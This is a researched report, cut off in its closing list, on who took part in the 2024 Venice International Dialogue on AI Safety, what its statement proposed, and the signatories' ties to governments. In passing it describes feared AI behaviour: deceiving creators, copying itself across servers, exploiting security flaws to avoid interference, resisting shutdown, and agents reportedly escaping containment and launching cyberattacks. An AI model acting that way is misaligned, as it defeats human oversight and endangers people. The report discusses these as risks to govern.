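# Who took part in the 2024 Venice dialogue on AI safety, and what it showed about contact between Chinese and Western scientists

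## The Venice meeting and its signatories

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings where Chinese and Western scientists discuss extreme risks from artificial intelligence and sign joint statements. The conveners, who founded the series in 2023, are the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The third meeting, held in Venice in September 2024, produced the "Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good" (the Venice statement), which a little over thirty people signed. A global public good benefits every country, and no country can withhold it from the others, so each has a reason to let the rest pay for it.

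IDAIS is a track 2 dialogue, meaning that its participants have no government mandate to negotiate. Official talks between governments are track 1. In May 2024, American and Chinese envoys held their governments' first official talks on AI in Geneva, while, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), experts from the two countries met unofficially in Thailand. IDAIS is one of several track 2 dialogues. Two years after the Geneva talks, ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cited the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI's count of 12 such dialogues between China and the West.

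Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a handbook for organisers, write that participants in unofficial, or "track 2", meetings may have close government contacts as long as they speak in a personal capacity. They expected Chinese participants to have closer government ties than American ones, and thought this might limit what the Chinese side could say. They also advised organisers to include people from third countries, keep confidential who said what, and consider publishing only some participants' names. Heide went on to run the organisation behind IDAIS, so the handbook is a fair guide to the organisers' aims. Its advice on publishing names is also a reason not to assume that a public list of participants is complete.

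### The meetings near Oxford and in Beijing

The first dialogue ran from 18 to 20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. According to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), which Zhang Ya-Qin heads, more than twenty scientists and governance experts attended, and only some signed the statement. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, includes the text and 19 names. The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, co-hosted by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). The participants agreed on "red lines" for AI development, which the organisers summarised in their release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Nobody, they agreed, should build systems that can copy or improve themselves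 autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. On the second day the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads.

Venice was supposed to answer the obvious next question, which is how anyone would enforce those red lines. (Two further dialogues have followed, in Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.)

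### Hosts, dates and format

The Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, organised the Venice meeting. The meeting took place at the Casa dei Tre Oci, a building that belongs to the institute's founder, the billionaire Nicolas Berggruen. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI companies, was then a project of FAR.AI, a US nonprofit research group. It has since become a separate nonprofit, as FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), though FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on its board.

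Accounts differ by a day on when the meeting began. IDAIS and most others give 5–8 September, while FAR.AI's press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, gives 6–8 September. Both describe a three-day event, so people may have arrived on the 5th and started work on the 6th. The group published the statement on Monday 16 September, when The New York Times reported it. Hadfield (2024), a signatory, posted the article, *AI Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'*, on a personal website under the same date.

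The order of events bears on who wrote the statement. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) describes a first day of sessions on early warning thresholds, AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that test advanced AI systems or research their risks), verification and international governance. Those sessions became the basis of the statement. Policymakers and other experts joined on the second day, and the scientists presented the statement to them.

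### What the signatories endorsed

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to treat safety as an area of academic and technical cooperation, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition on development of AI capabilities". It proposed three processes. The first was a set of emergency preparedness agreements, under which national AI safety authorities would work together through an international body. The authorities would commit to registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires (warning signs that call for a response) and drawing up contingency plans, and countries could make market access depend on compliance. The second was a safety assurance framework, which would require developers to present a "safety case" before deploying any model above a set level of capability. A safety case would be a quantitative analysis that would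 convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent audits would take place before deployment, and monitoring would follow it. The third was independent research on safety and verification, which would develop ways for a state to check a developer's claims, and perhaps one day another state's claims, through audits, software records or mechanisms on chips.

The amount of funding for this research seems to have been negotiated. In the final text, the signatories ask for funds that grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. But in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema, Gardels printed a version of the statement with a target of one third, the same share that the 2023 signatories had asked leading developers to commit to safety. Most likely, Noema had an earlier draft and somebody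 later softened the figure. The signatories at Ditchley Park had already called AI safety "a global public good" eleven months before Venice, so Gardels was too generous in presenting Venice as the first consensus of its kind between scientists of East and West. Venice's contribution was detail about institutions.

### Who was in the room

This report distinguishes participants, who joined the discussions in person or remotely, from signatories, who put their names to the statement. The published accounts make clear whether some people took part, signed or did both, but they don't include this information for most.

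Ten of the signatories were almost certainly in Venice. The four conveners posed there for a photograph. Meaghan Tobin, who covered the statement for The New York Times, reported that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Dawn Nakagawa, the president of the Berggruen Institute, took part in the meeting. The fullest account is a Chinese one, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), which has a picture of Hadfield with Zhang HongJiang, the founding chairman of BAAI. It also names three guests who came on the second day:

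- Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank
- Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, the committee that drafts European technical standards for AI

All three guests signed the text, but by the organisers' account of the timetable, others had worked it out before the guests arrived. Their signatures are good evidence that they agreed with the text, but not that they shaped it.

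Four people took part remotely, according to two accounts that do not conflict but are each incomplete. Tobin reported that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, joined remotely, but did not mention anyone else doing so. Tsinghua AIR did not mention Hinton and reported that three Chinese participants joined remotely: Fu Ying, a former diplomat; Xue Lan, a governance scholar; and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The three Chinese signatories best known for work on policy and governance therefore did not attend in person.

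The available accounts don't establish whether the other 19 signatories attended in Venice, joined remotely or only signed. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reported "additional participants and signatories" from several institutions, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The academy's only signatory was Zeng, who took part remotely, so the listing of an institution there doesn't prove that anyone from it travelled to Venice.

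### Who signed

The organisers' lists of who signed the Venice statement differ. A copy of the IDAIS page from after the Shanghai meeting has 31 names, and another version of the list has 33. The two extra names are Zhang Ya-Qin and Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The archived text of the statement has no signatures, so it does not show which list is correct.

The shorter list is almost certainly wrong to omit Zhang, who called the meeting, attended it and supplied a quotation for the press release. Song signed both earlier statements, so a third signature is plausible, but the accounts of the Venice meeting do not mention Song. The longer list also contains a mistake. It includes Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum among the signatories of the first statement, but McGurk is not on the list that CHAI published at the time. The safest count is 32 signatories, with Song as a possible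 thirty-third.

The table follows the longer list and marks the two disputed names with a dagger. It sorts people by where they worked, not by nationality. It uses their posts as of September 2024, because the organisers have updated the titles since. For example, the organisers now list Hinton as a Nobel laureate, but he won the prize a month after the meeting. They now list Bengio as scientific adviser to Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal, but according to Mila he was still its scientific director that September. Hadfield was then moving from Toronto to Johns Hopkins University.

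| Place of work | Universities | AI laboratories and companies | Public bodies, think tanks and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (12) | Tsinghua: Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin†, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, He Tianxing, Tang Jie (also Zhipu AI). Peking University: Yang Yaodong | BAAI: Zhang HongJiang, Wang Zhongyuan. Shanghai AI Laboratory: Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao | Chinese Academy of Sciences: Zeng Yi |
| United States (11) | Berkeley: Stuart Russell, Dawn Song†. Johns Hopkins: Gillian Hadfield | Anthropic: Sam Bowman (also New York University) | Carnegie Endowment: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Berggruen Institute: Dawn Nakagawa. FAR.AI: Adam Gleave. Safe AI Forum: Fynn Heide, Conor McGurk, Isabella Duan, Saad Siddiqui |
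| Canada (3) | Montréal: Yoshua Bengio (also Mila). Toronto: Geoffrey Hinton | Mila: Benjamin Prud'homme | |
| Europe (4) | Oxford: Robert Trager. ETH Zurich: Chen Xin | | JTC 21: Sebastian Hallensleben. Former president of Ireland: Mary Robinson |
| Singapore (2) | Nanyang Technological University: Lam Kwok-Yan (also Singapore's AI safety institute) | | Infocomm Media Development Authority: Ong Chen Hui |
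| No post listed (1) | | | Dan Baer |

Twelve of the 33 signatories worked at institutions in China, half of them at Tsinghua. Five signatories were staff of the organisers, and a sixth, Nakagawa, ran the institute that hosted the meeting. Without those six, the Chinese share rises from 36% to 44%. Chinese participation was therefore substantial, but it came from a narrow group, and some of its members were close colleagues. He Tianxing, for instance, was an assistant professor in the Tsinghua institute that Yao led, and also worked at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao was dean.

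According to the lists that CHAI and IDAIS published for the first two meetings, 18 of the 33 Venice signatories had signed at least one earlier statement and 15 had not. Guest and colleagues had described a trade-off between bringing back the same people, which strengthens relationships, and inviting newcomers, which creates more of them.

### Laboratories, companies and Singapore

BAAI had two signatories and is the hardest of these institutions to compare with a Western one. Guest and colleagues call it a quasi-government organisation with arguably no American equivalent. It receives funding from the central government and the city of Beijing, and was among the leading developers of advanced models when they wrote. Wang Zhongyuan was its director in 2024. Zhang HongJiang, its first chairman, had by then handed over to Huang Tiejun, who signed in Beijing but not in Venice.

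Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao were research scientists at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to AI Safety in China, the laboratory's governance research centre had become a partner two months before Venice in a new AI safety and governance laboratory set up by several Shanghai government bureaus. Yang Yaodong led a research group at Peking University that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. All three were working researchers in early or mid-career, unlike most of the senior signatories.

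Only two companies that build large AI models had people on the list. Tang Jie was chief scientist of Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up, and a professor at Tsinghua. Sam Bowman was a member of technical staff at Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, and an associate professor at New York University. Bowman appears to have been the first person from a leading Western AI developer to sign an IDAIS statement, but an employee's signature does not bind an employer. Guest and colleagues had warned that participants should understand the limits of one another's influence, or trust will suffer when a participant's organisation acts against the views that person expressed.

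The two participants closest to government came from Singapore. Lam Kwok-Yan was executive director of the Digital Trust Centre, which houses the country's AI safety institute, and Ong Chen Hui was an assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Ong's participation made the dialogue slightly more like a track 1.5 meeting, in which officials join outside experts in an unofficial capacity. Singapore was also a natural choice for a third country. Guest and colleagues had singled it out, along with Switzerland, as having fairly good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

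### Who was absent

No serving minister from the United States, China or any other country signed the statement. It relies heavily on AI safety institutes, but only Singapore's had a signatory, although Britain and the United States also had institutes by then. At the Beijing meeting in March, the scientists met senior Chinese officials after finishing that meeting's statement, but the second-day guests the organisers named for Venice were a former head of state, the president of a think tank and the chair of a standards committee.

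Most of the large AI companies were missing too. Nobody signed from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent or ByteDance. Fewer Chinese companies were represented than at the Beijing meeting, for which the IDAIS list includes ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, and the chief executives of Zhipu AI and of RealAI, a smaller AI security company. By September only Zhipu remained, represented by Tang instead of its chief executive. Fu Hongyu, who directed AI governance at Alibaba's research institute, took no part in the dialogue but told Tobin that collaboration was crucial because regulating AI is "not like regulating a mature technology".

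## The scientists: Bengio, Yao, Zhang, Russell and Hinton

The list included no serving ministers and few companies, so the Venice statement relied mostly on the standing of its scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton had all won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The International Dialogues on AI Safety website lists only Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin as conveners, and so did Tsinghua University in 2026. One newsletter lists Hinton as a convener, but he is not one.

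All five had warned publicly about extreme risks from AI before Venice, so their signing was no surprise. They differ much more in their access to people who could act on the statement.

### Yoshua Bengio

In September 2024 Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila. He is known for his work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, on which nearly all current AI depends. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for this work with Hinton and Yann LeCun, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* page describes him as the world's most cited computer scientist. The policy paper *Taking control* (2023) quotes his warning that, without precautions, people could lose control of rogue AI systems in "as little as a few years".

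Bengio had the most formal role with governments of the five. In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments commissioned a scientific assessment of advanced AI, and Britain chose Bengio to lead it. The assessment, now called the International AI Safety Report, reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on how to manage those risks. It makes no policy recommendations. Independent writers draft each edition and decide the final text after taking comments from government-nominated experts, companies, civil society groups and senior advisers, who are leading researchers.

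Several Venice signatories had already worked on the May 2024 interim edition of Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Yao, Zhang, Russell and Dawn Song were among the senior advisers, Zeng Yi was China's nominee to the expert panel, and Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila worked in the secretariat. Hinton joined Yao, Zhang and Russell as a senior adviser for the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and all four kept the role in 2026. Senior advisers comment on a draft, but the report carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent their views or those of any government, so Yao's and Zhang's names are evidence of technical cooperation and not of Chinese endorsement.

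China has stayed in this process, while the United States appears to have left it. In 2024 the American nominee was an official at the Department of Commerce. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 countries with nominees on the panel, including China but not the United States.

Bengio's main new role since Venice is at the United Nations. The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs on 3 March. The panel assesses the opportunities and risks of non-military AI every year but cannot set rules. No country may have more than two members. China's two, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, did not sign the Venice statement, so Bengio now has Chinese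 colleagues from outside that group. Members must disclose their interests, but Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses.

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Mila. The United Nations published Bengio's statement on the report, in which he said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase.

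Bengio now asks for more than the pre-deployment safety case he endorsed in Venice. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, he asked that developers also show independent experts that a system is safe to train. He called for licences for the most advanced AI and compulsory liability insurance because, he said, AI agents from leading companies had in recent months escaped containment and launched cyberattacks, contrary to their instructions.

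### Andrew Yao

In September 2024, Yao was dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its new College of AI. He was born in China, spent thirty years at American universities and returned in 2004. He won the Turing Award in 2000 for work on the theory of computation, including cryptography, and is still the only Chinese winner. In one of his best-known problems, two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing how much money they have. The problem has something in common with verification as the Venice statement describes it, since a state may need to check claims about an AI system whose details the developer wants to keep secret.

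At Tsinghua, Yao created the Yao Class, a highly selective programme whose graduates have founded leading AI start-ups. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, writes that Yao is perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China and has significant influence in policy circles.

The best public evidence of Yao's political standing is a letter from Xi Jinping, reported in June 2024, replying to one Yao had written about his twenty years of work at Tsinghua. According to Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024), Xi praised Yao's devotion to the nation and hoped he would do more to train innovative people and help China move towards self-reliance in science and technology. Xinhua's account does not mention AI safety. The letter shows that the leadership valued Yao, but its stated reasons have more to do with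 advancing Chinese technology than with restraining it.

About three weeks later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's most prominent annual AI gathering, Yao gave his starkest warning. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, quote him as saying that people had suddenly found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. He thought the destruction could come from the nature of the machines or from malicious people. His warning was conditional on inaction, and the quoted passage gives no date or probability. Even so, it was remarkable for a scientist whom Xi had just praised to say this at such a public event.

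Other senior Chinese scientists were less alarmed. Gao Wen had co-written a 2021 paper on the catastrophic risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks), but Sheehan reports that at the same conference he described AGI as a distant possibility. Yao and Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety. A year later, Yao told Yicai in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* that AGI was arriving faster than expected and that it lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. Computer scientists can often prove that a conventional algorithm will do what it should, but nobody can yet do that for a large neural network.

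Since Venice, Yao has helped build CnAISDA, the network that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes. He has also stayed in contact with the organisers of IDAIS. His Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute was a partner in the 2025 dialogue, and in March 2026 he received a delegation at Tsinghua from the Safe AI Forum.

### Zhang Ya-Qin

Zhang, an engineer, came to AI safety from industry. He worked on digital video, helped build up Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, and was president of Baidu, China's largest search company, from 2014 to 2019. By September 2024 he was a chair professor at Tsinghua and the founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research.

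He was also among the first senior figures in Chinese AI to speak publicly about its dangers after the release of ChatGPT. Sheehan includes him and Yao in a small group who did so in the first half of 2023. That year Zhang, a former head of a technology company, compared AI to nuclear technology and said that, if humanity had had the choice, it might have been best never to discover materials such as uranium and radium.

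Zhang's access to the Chinese government is harder to document than Yao's. Singer and colleagues profile four notable people who helped to build CnAISDA (Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi), but not Zhang. His clearest official connection is to a foreign project, the International AI Safety Report, which he has advised since its interim edition. His long corporate career probably matters more to IDAIS, because few of the other Chinese signatories had run a large company. He remains a convener and signed the 2026 London declaration with Bengio, Yao and Russell.

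### Stuart Russell

Russell held the Smith-Zadeh Chair in Engineering at Berkeley, where he had founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He and Peter Norvig wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. Unlike Bengio and Hinton, he had worked on the control of advanced AI for years before ChatGPT, and he set out his argument in *Human Compatible* (2019).

The argument starts from the way engineers usually build AI, which is to give a machine an objective and have it look for the best way to achieve it. If they leave out something that people care about, a capable machine may sacrifice it. The machine also has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then no longer achieve its objective. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine has reason to ask for guidance and to accept being switched off, because a person's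 wish to switch it off is evidence that it is doing something wrong.

Russell and Bengio testified on AI to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Russell has been a senior adviser to every edition of the International AI Safety Report, but he has no government post comparable to Bengio's. Since Venice, he has mainly worked to keep the dialogues going, and he took part in both the Shanghai and London meetings.

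### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, joined the Venice meeting remotely. He had worked on neural networks for decades when most researchers thought them unpromising, and in October 2024 he won the Nobel Prize in Physics for that work. He also worked on machine learning at Google for a decade and taught Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI could soon be beyond our control*).

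Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the risks of AI. He has long put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to Zhang Xinyue (2025), a journalist at the technology site TMTPost. This is a personal judgement, and other experts' estimates vary enormously. His explanation of the danger is similar to Russell's. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2025, he said that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals that people give them, as Jin and Qian (2025) reported in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC in Shanghai*.

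The scientists agree less about how to make AI safe. Hinton doubts that people can keep a superintelligent system submissive, and in August 2025 he suggested designing AI with something like "maternal instincts", so that it cares about people even when it is smarter than they are. Russell wants machines that defer to people. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that studies systems that do not act as agents with their own objectives. According to ChinaTechNews' *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he thinks that alignment is solvable, but that without a solution some AIs will almost certainly become smart enough to get past human defences. The Venice statement did not have to settle these differences, because a developer can build a safety case around any design if the evidence is good enough.

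Hinton has played a smaller role in the dialogues than his fame might suggest. He did not sign the first statement and was not a senior adviser to the interim safety report. Since Venice, he has advised on both full editions of the report and taken part in the Shanghai dialogue.

### The *Science* article

In May 2024, four months before Venice, *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". The paper had 25 authors, at least seven of whom later signed the Venice statement: Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Zhang, Russell, Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield. Dawn Song was also an author, but it is uncertain whether she signed the statement. The authors also included people from well outside computer science, such as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

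In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued that AI might outperform people in many critical fields within the current decade or the next. Each year, spending on training leading models was tripling and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

The article describes two ways people could lose control of AI. In the first, developers accidentally create a system with undesirable goals, because the training reward does not fully capture what they intended or because the system encounters situations its training data did not cover. The system might then win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers and exploit security flaws to avoid interference. In the second, which requires no scheming by the system, companies, governments and armies hand over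 more and more decisions to AI because anyone who pays for careful human checking risks losing to a competitor who does not.

The authors wanted large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. People who disagreed about how fast AI would advance could still support such rules, because they would stay looser if progress was slow. Regulators would require developers to register their most advanced systems, report incidents and admit outside auditors from the start of development. Developers would have to make safety cases, and governments would need the power to license exceptionally capable systems or halt their development.

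Much of the Venice statement was therefore not new to its leading signatories, and neither was the one-third target in Noema's version of it. The statement added more on relations between countries, whereas the earlier article deals mainly with national institutions and mentions international agreements only briefly.

The article also shows that these scientists had working ties before the Venice meeting. Its first version appeared in October 2023, the month of the first dialogue, and 25 people probably needed more than a few weeks to agree on a text. Co-authorship does not prove close collaboration, since some authors may have done little more than comment on drafts, but Yao, Zhang and Xue had publicly committed themselves to the argument alongside Western colleagues. The conveners and several of their guests therefore agreed on most of the Venice consensus before they met, which made it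 easier to reach but also makes it weaker evidence of what Chinese and Western scientists in general believe.

### Ties to governments and industry

Yao fits Guest and colleagues' expectation that the Chinese participants would be closer to government than the Western ones. Zhang fits it less well on the public evidence. Bengio is an exception on the Western side because his official roles are more extensive than Yao's. He has worked for a British-led project and a UN panel, and he has addressed the Security Council. These roles connect him to many governments, but the absence of an American nominee from the 2026 safety report suggests that they give him little influence over the US government. Russell and Hinton have mostly advised and persuaded from outside government.

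Sheehan offers a reason why academics of the same rank can have different influence in the two countries. Chinese academics tend to make up the government's advisory bodies, and Chinese business leaders are less willing or able to shape public debate. In the United States, technology executives often dominate the debate. If that is right, a dialogue between professors includes people Beijing is used to consulting but leaves out many of the most influential people on the American side.

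None of the five was working for a major AI developer in September 2024. Zhang had left Baidu and Hinton had left Google, while Yao and Hinton have links to the industry partly through former students. These connections could help them get companies to listen, and leaving Google made it easier for Hinton to criticise the industry. But none of the five had the authority to promise that a company would register its models or submit a safety case.

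## The governance experts and former officials

Most of the Venice statement's proposals are administrative: safety authorities, registers of models, audits, and agreements between states. Famous scientists could draw attention to the statement, but a smaller group of signatories knew how governments adopt such measures. Three of them (Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi) were Chinese and joined remotely. The other five were Western, with backgrounds ranging from European technical standards to the presidency of Ireland.

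### Xue Lan

Xue is a professor of public policy at Tsinghua, where he heads the Institute for AI International Governance. He is also dean of Schwarzman College, whose master's programme takes about 80% of its students from outside China. Singer and colleagues call him an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. This was two years before the dialogues began, so he did not get the idea from them.

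Both Chinese conveners served on his institute's academic committee. Yao chaired it and Zhang Ya-Qin was a member, according to Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024).

Xue is calmer than Yao in public. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, where Yao warned that inaction would mean elimination, Xue said that AI's risks "may pose threats to society over the long term", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024). At a forum his institute hosted, he argued that no single regulator could manage AI alone, according to SHINE's *Forum highlights challenges and solutions for global AI governance*. At a Concordia AI forum on 5 July, he proposed more spending on safety research, more cooperation between technical experts, and "agile governance", which roughly means rules that regulators keep revising as the technology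 changes (Concordia AI, 2024). He also favoured self-regulation by industry. The Venice statement goes further and would add compulsory testing and outside audits to companies' voluntary commitments.

Xue has remained prominent. At the end of July 2026, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview with him on the risks of AI and China's responsibility for governing it, as Pekingnology reported.

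### Fu Ying

Fu served as vice foreign minister, and few women have risen higher in China's foreign ministry. She now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks for years. In 2019 she led work on a set of principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable.

The month before Venice, her centre and the Brookings Institution published interim findings on a joint glossary of AI terms, which AI Safety in China included in its reading list. Such a glossary matters because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out, and balancing security with development is one of Xi Jinping's main themes. Two delegations can therefore sign the same sentence about AI safety but have different ideas of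 what it covers.

Fu also disagrees with Bengio about releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. Bengio has warned that doing this with increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. In an article for the South China Morning Post in February 2025, Fu granted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Many of the leading developers of open models are Chinese, so her argument suits her country's industry, though that does not make it wrong. The Venice statement does not mention open models, but its signatories asked for monitoring after deployment and for ways to shut a model down safely. It is hard to see how a developer could do either once thousands of strangers have copied the model.

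### Zeng Yi

Zeng, the technical researcher of the three, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and works on brain-inspired AI as well as ethics and safety. He has told the UN Security Council that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. He also sits on what appears to be the national committee that issued the 2021 norms under Xue.

On 3 September 2024, two days before the Venice meeting, several bureaus of the Beijing city government set up the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance with Zeng as its head. His deputy came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. According to Singer and colleagues, the institute appears to run safety evaluations of Chinese models. Zeng therefore came closest among the Chinese signatories to running an AI safety institute, although his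 belonged to a city.

He was also a member of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its members served as individuals and not for their organisations, according to *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024), the Chinese edition of the body's final report. The body recommended an independent scientific panel, according to an article from Fudan University. That panel was later created, and Bengio now co-chairs it. Zeng is not on it, but Bengio already had a link to one of its Chinese members, the Alibaba Cloud founder Wang Jian. In September 2024, Wang, Zeng and Bengio all signed the Manhattan Declaration, a call by 21 researchers and policy experts for an inclusive scientific understanding of AI.

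At Concordia AI's forum in July, Zeng asked the UN to create a central AI office like the EU's. The Venice statement proposes an international body but does not suggest placing it in the UN, China's usual choice. Zeng has continued to work with Western researchers. According to China Daily (2025), the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, released a report in November 2025 on a global framework for AI safety, produced by a programme that Zeng led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge.

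### Where "global public good" came from

Two months before Venice, several Chinese institutions released a report called *AI Safety as Global Public Goods* at the World AI Conference. Singer and colleagues say that Xue was its lead drafter. The Venice statement has a similar title, which might suggest that the Chinese participants supplied the idea.

Xue's part in writing the Chinese report is not entirely clear. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) cites the report under eight names followed by "et al.", and Xue's is not among the eight. He may have directed the work without being listed near the top.

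Blomquist and colleagues also compare the Chinese report with the Venice statement, which uses the same phrase to mean something rather different. The Venice signatories were concerned with advanced AI and catastrophe, and the good they wanted countries to share consisted mainly of technical protocols for verifying claims about a model or responding to an emergency. The Chinese authors considered the whole of AI governance, with safety alongside reliability and fairness. They wanted countries to share the ability to govern, through exchanges of knowledge and policy experience among many kinds of organisation.

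Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *西岸对话* (2024), published at about the same time, gives a better idea of what this meant in practice. It is the founding text of the West Bund Dialogue, a Chinese network on AI safety and governance, whose founders also wrote of building "AI safety global public goods". They planned regular meetings, shared case studies, standards and policy tools, and peer review. They wanted responsibilities to match the level of risk, with incentives for companies and others to take part. The co-sponsors included Xue's institute and the research arms of Alibaba and Tencent, two of the companies missing from Venice. The text has nothing like the Venice proposal to make market access depend on compliance.

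No source shows that the Chinese report shaped the Venice statement. The phrase cannot have started with the report, because the signatories at Ditchley Park had used it nine months earlier, and the dialogues may even have influenced the report. The people involved had chances to exchange ideas. Xue, Zeng, Cuéllar and Trager, all future Venice signatories, spoke in the same session of Concordia AI's forum that July, and Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin spoke earlier the same day. Blomquist and colleagues' list of authors includes Trager and two Chinese scholars, Zhao Jing and Jia Kai, whose names match two of the eight on the Chinese report. Some of these authors would have been well placed to mention any known borrowing.

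Chinese leaders have since used similar words about sharing AI technology itself. In July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Premier Li Qiang said that AI should be an international public good and linked this to building up the capacity of developing countries. The Venice signatories, by contrast, wanted countries to cooperate on safety while continuing to compete over the technology.

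### CnAISDA

In September 2024 China had no national AI safety institute, and several groups seemed to want to become it. Britain and the United States had announced theirs at Bletchley Park the previous November. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when comments by the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute. The following month the Communist Party's leadership made an AI safety supervision system one of its policy goals. Singer and colleagues describe the months that followed as a period of rumours, new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that claimed to represent the Chinese institute. Meanwhile, ten members founded an international network of such institutes without China, although individual Chinese experts attended some of its first meetings.

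The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its debut in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue's institute and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the side event. Xue introduced the association as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, and Yao gave the keynote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Fu publicised the association at another event in Paris and in her newspaper article, though the association's website did not mention her.

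CnAISDA is a network of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
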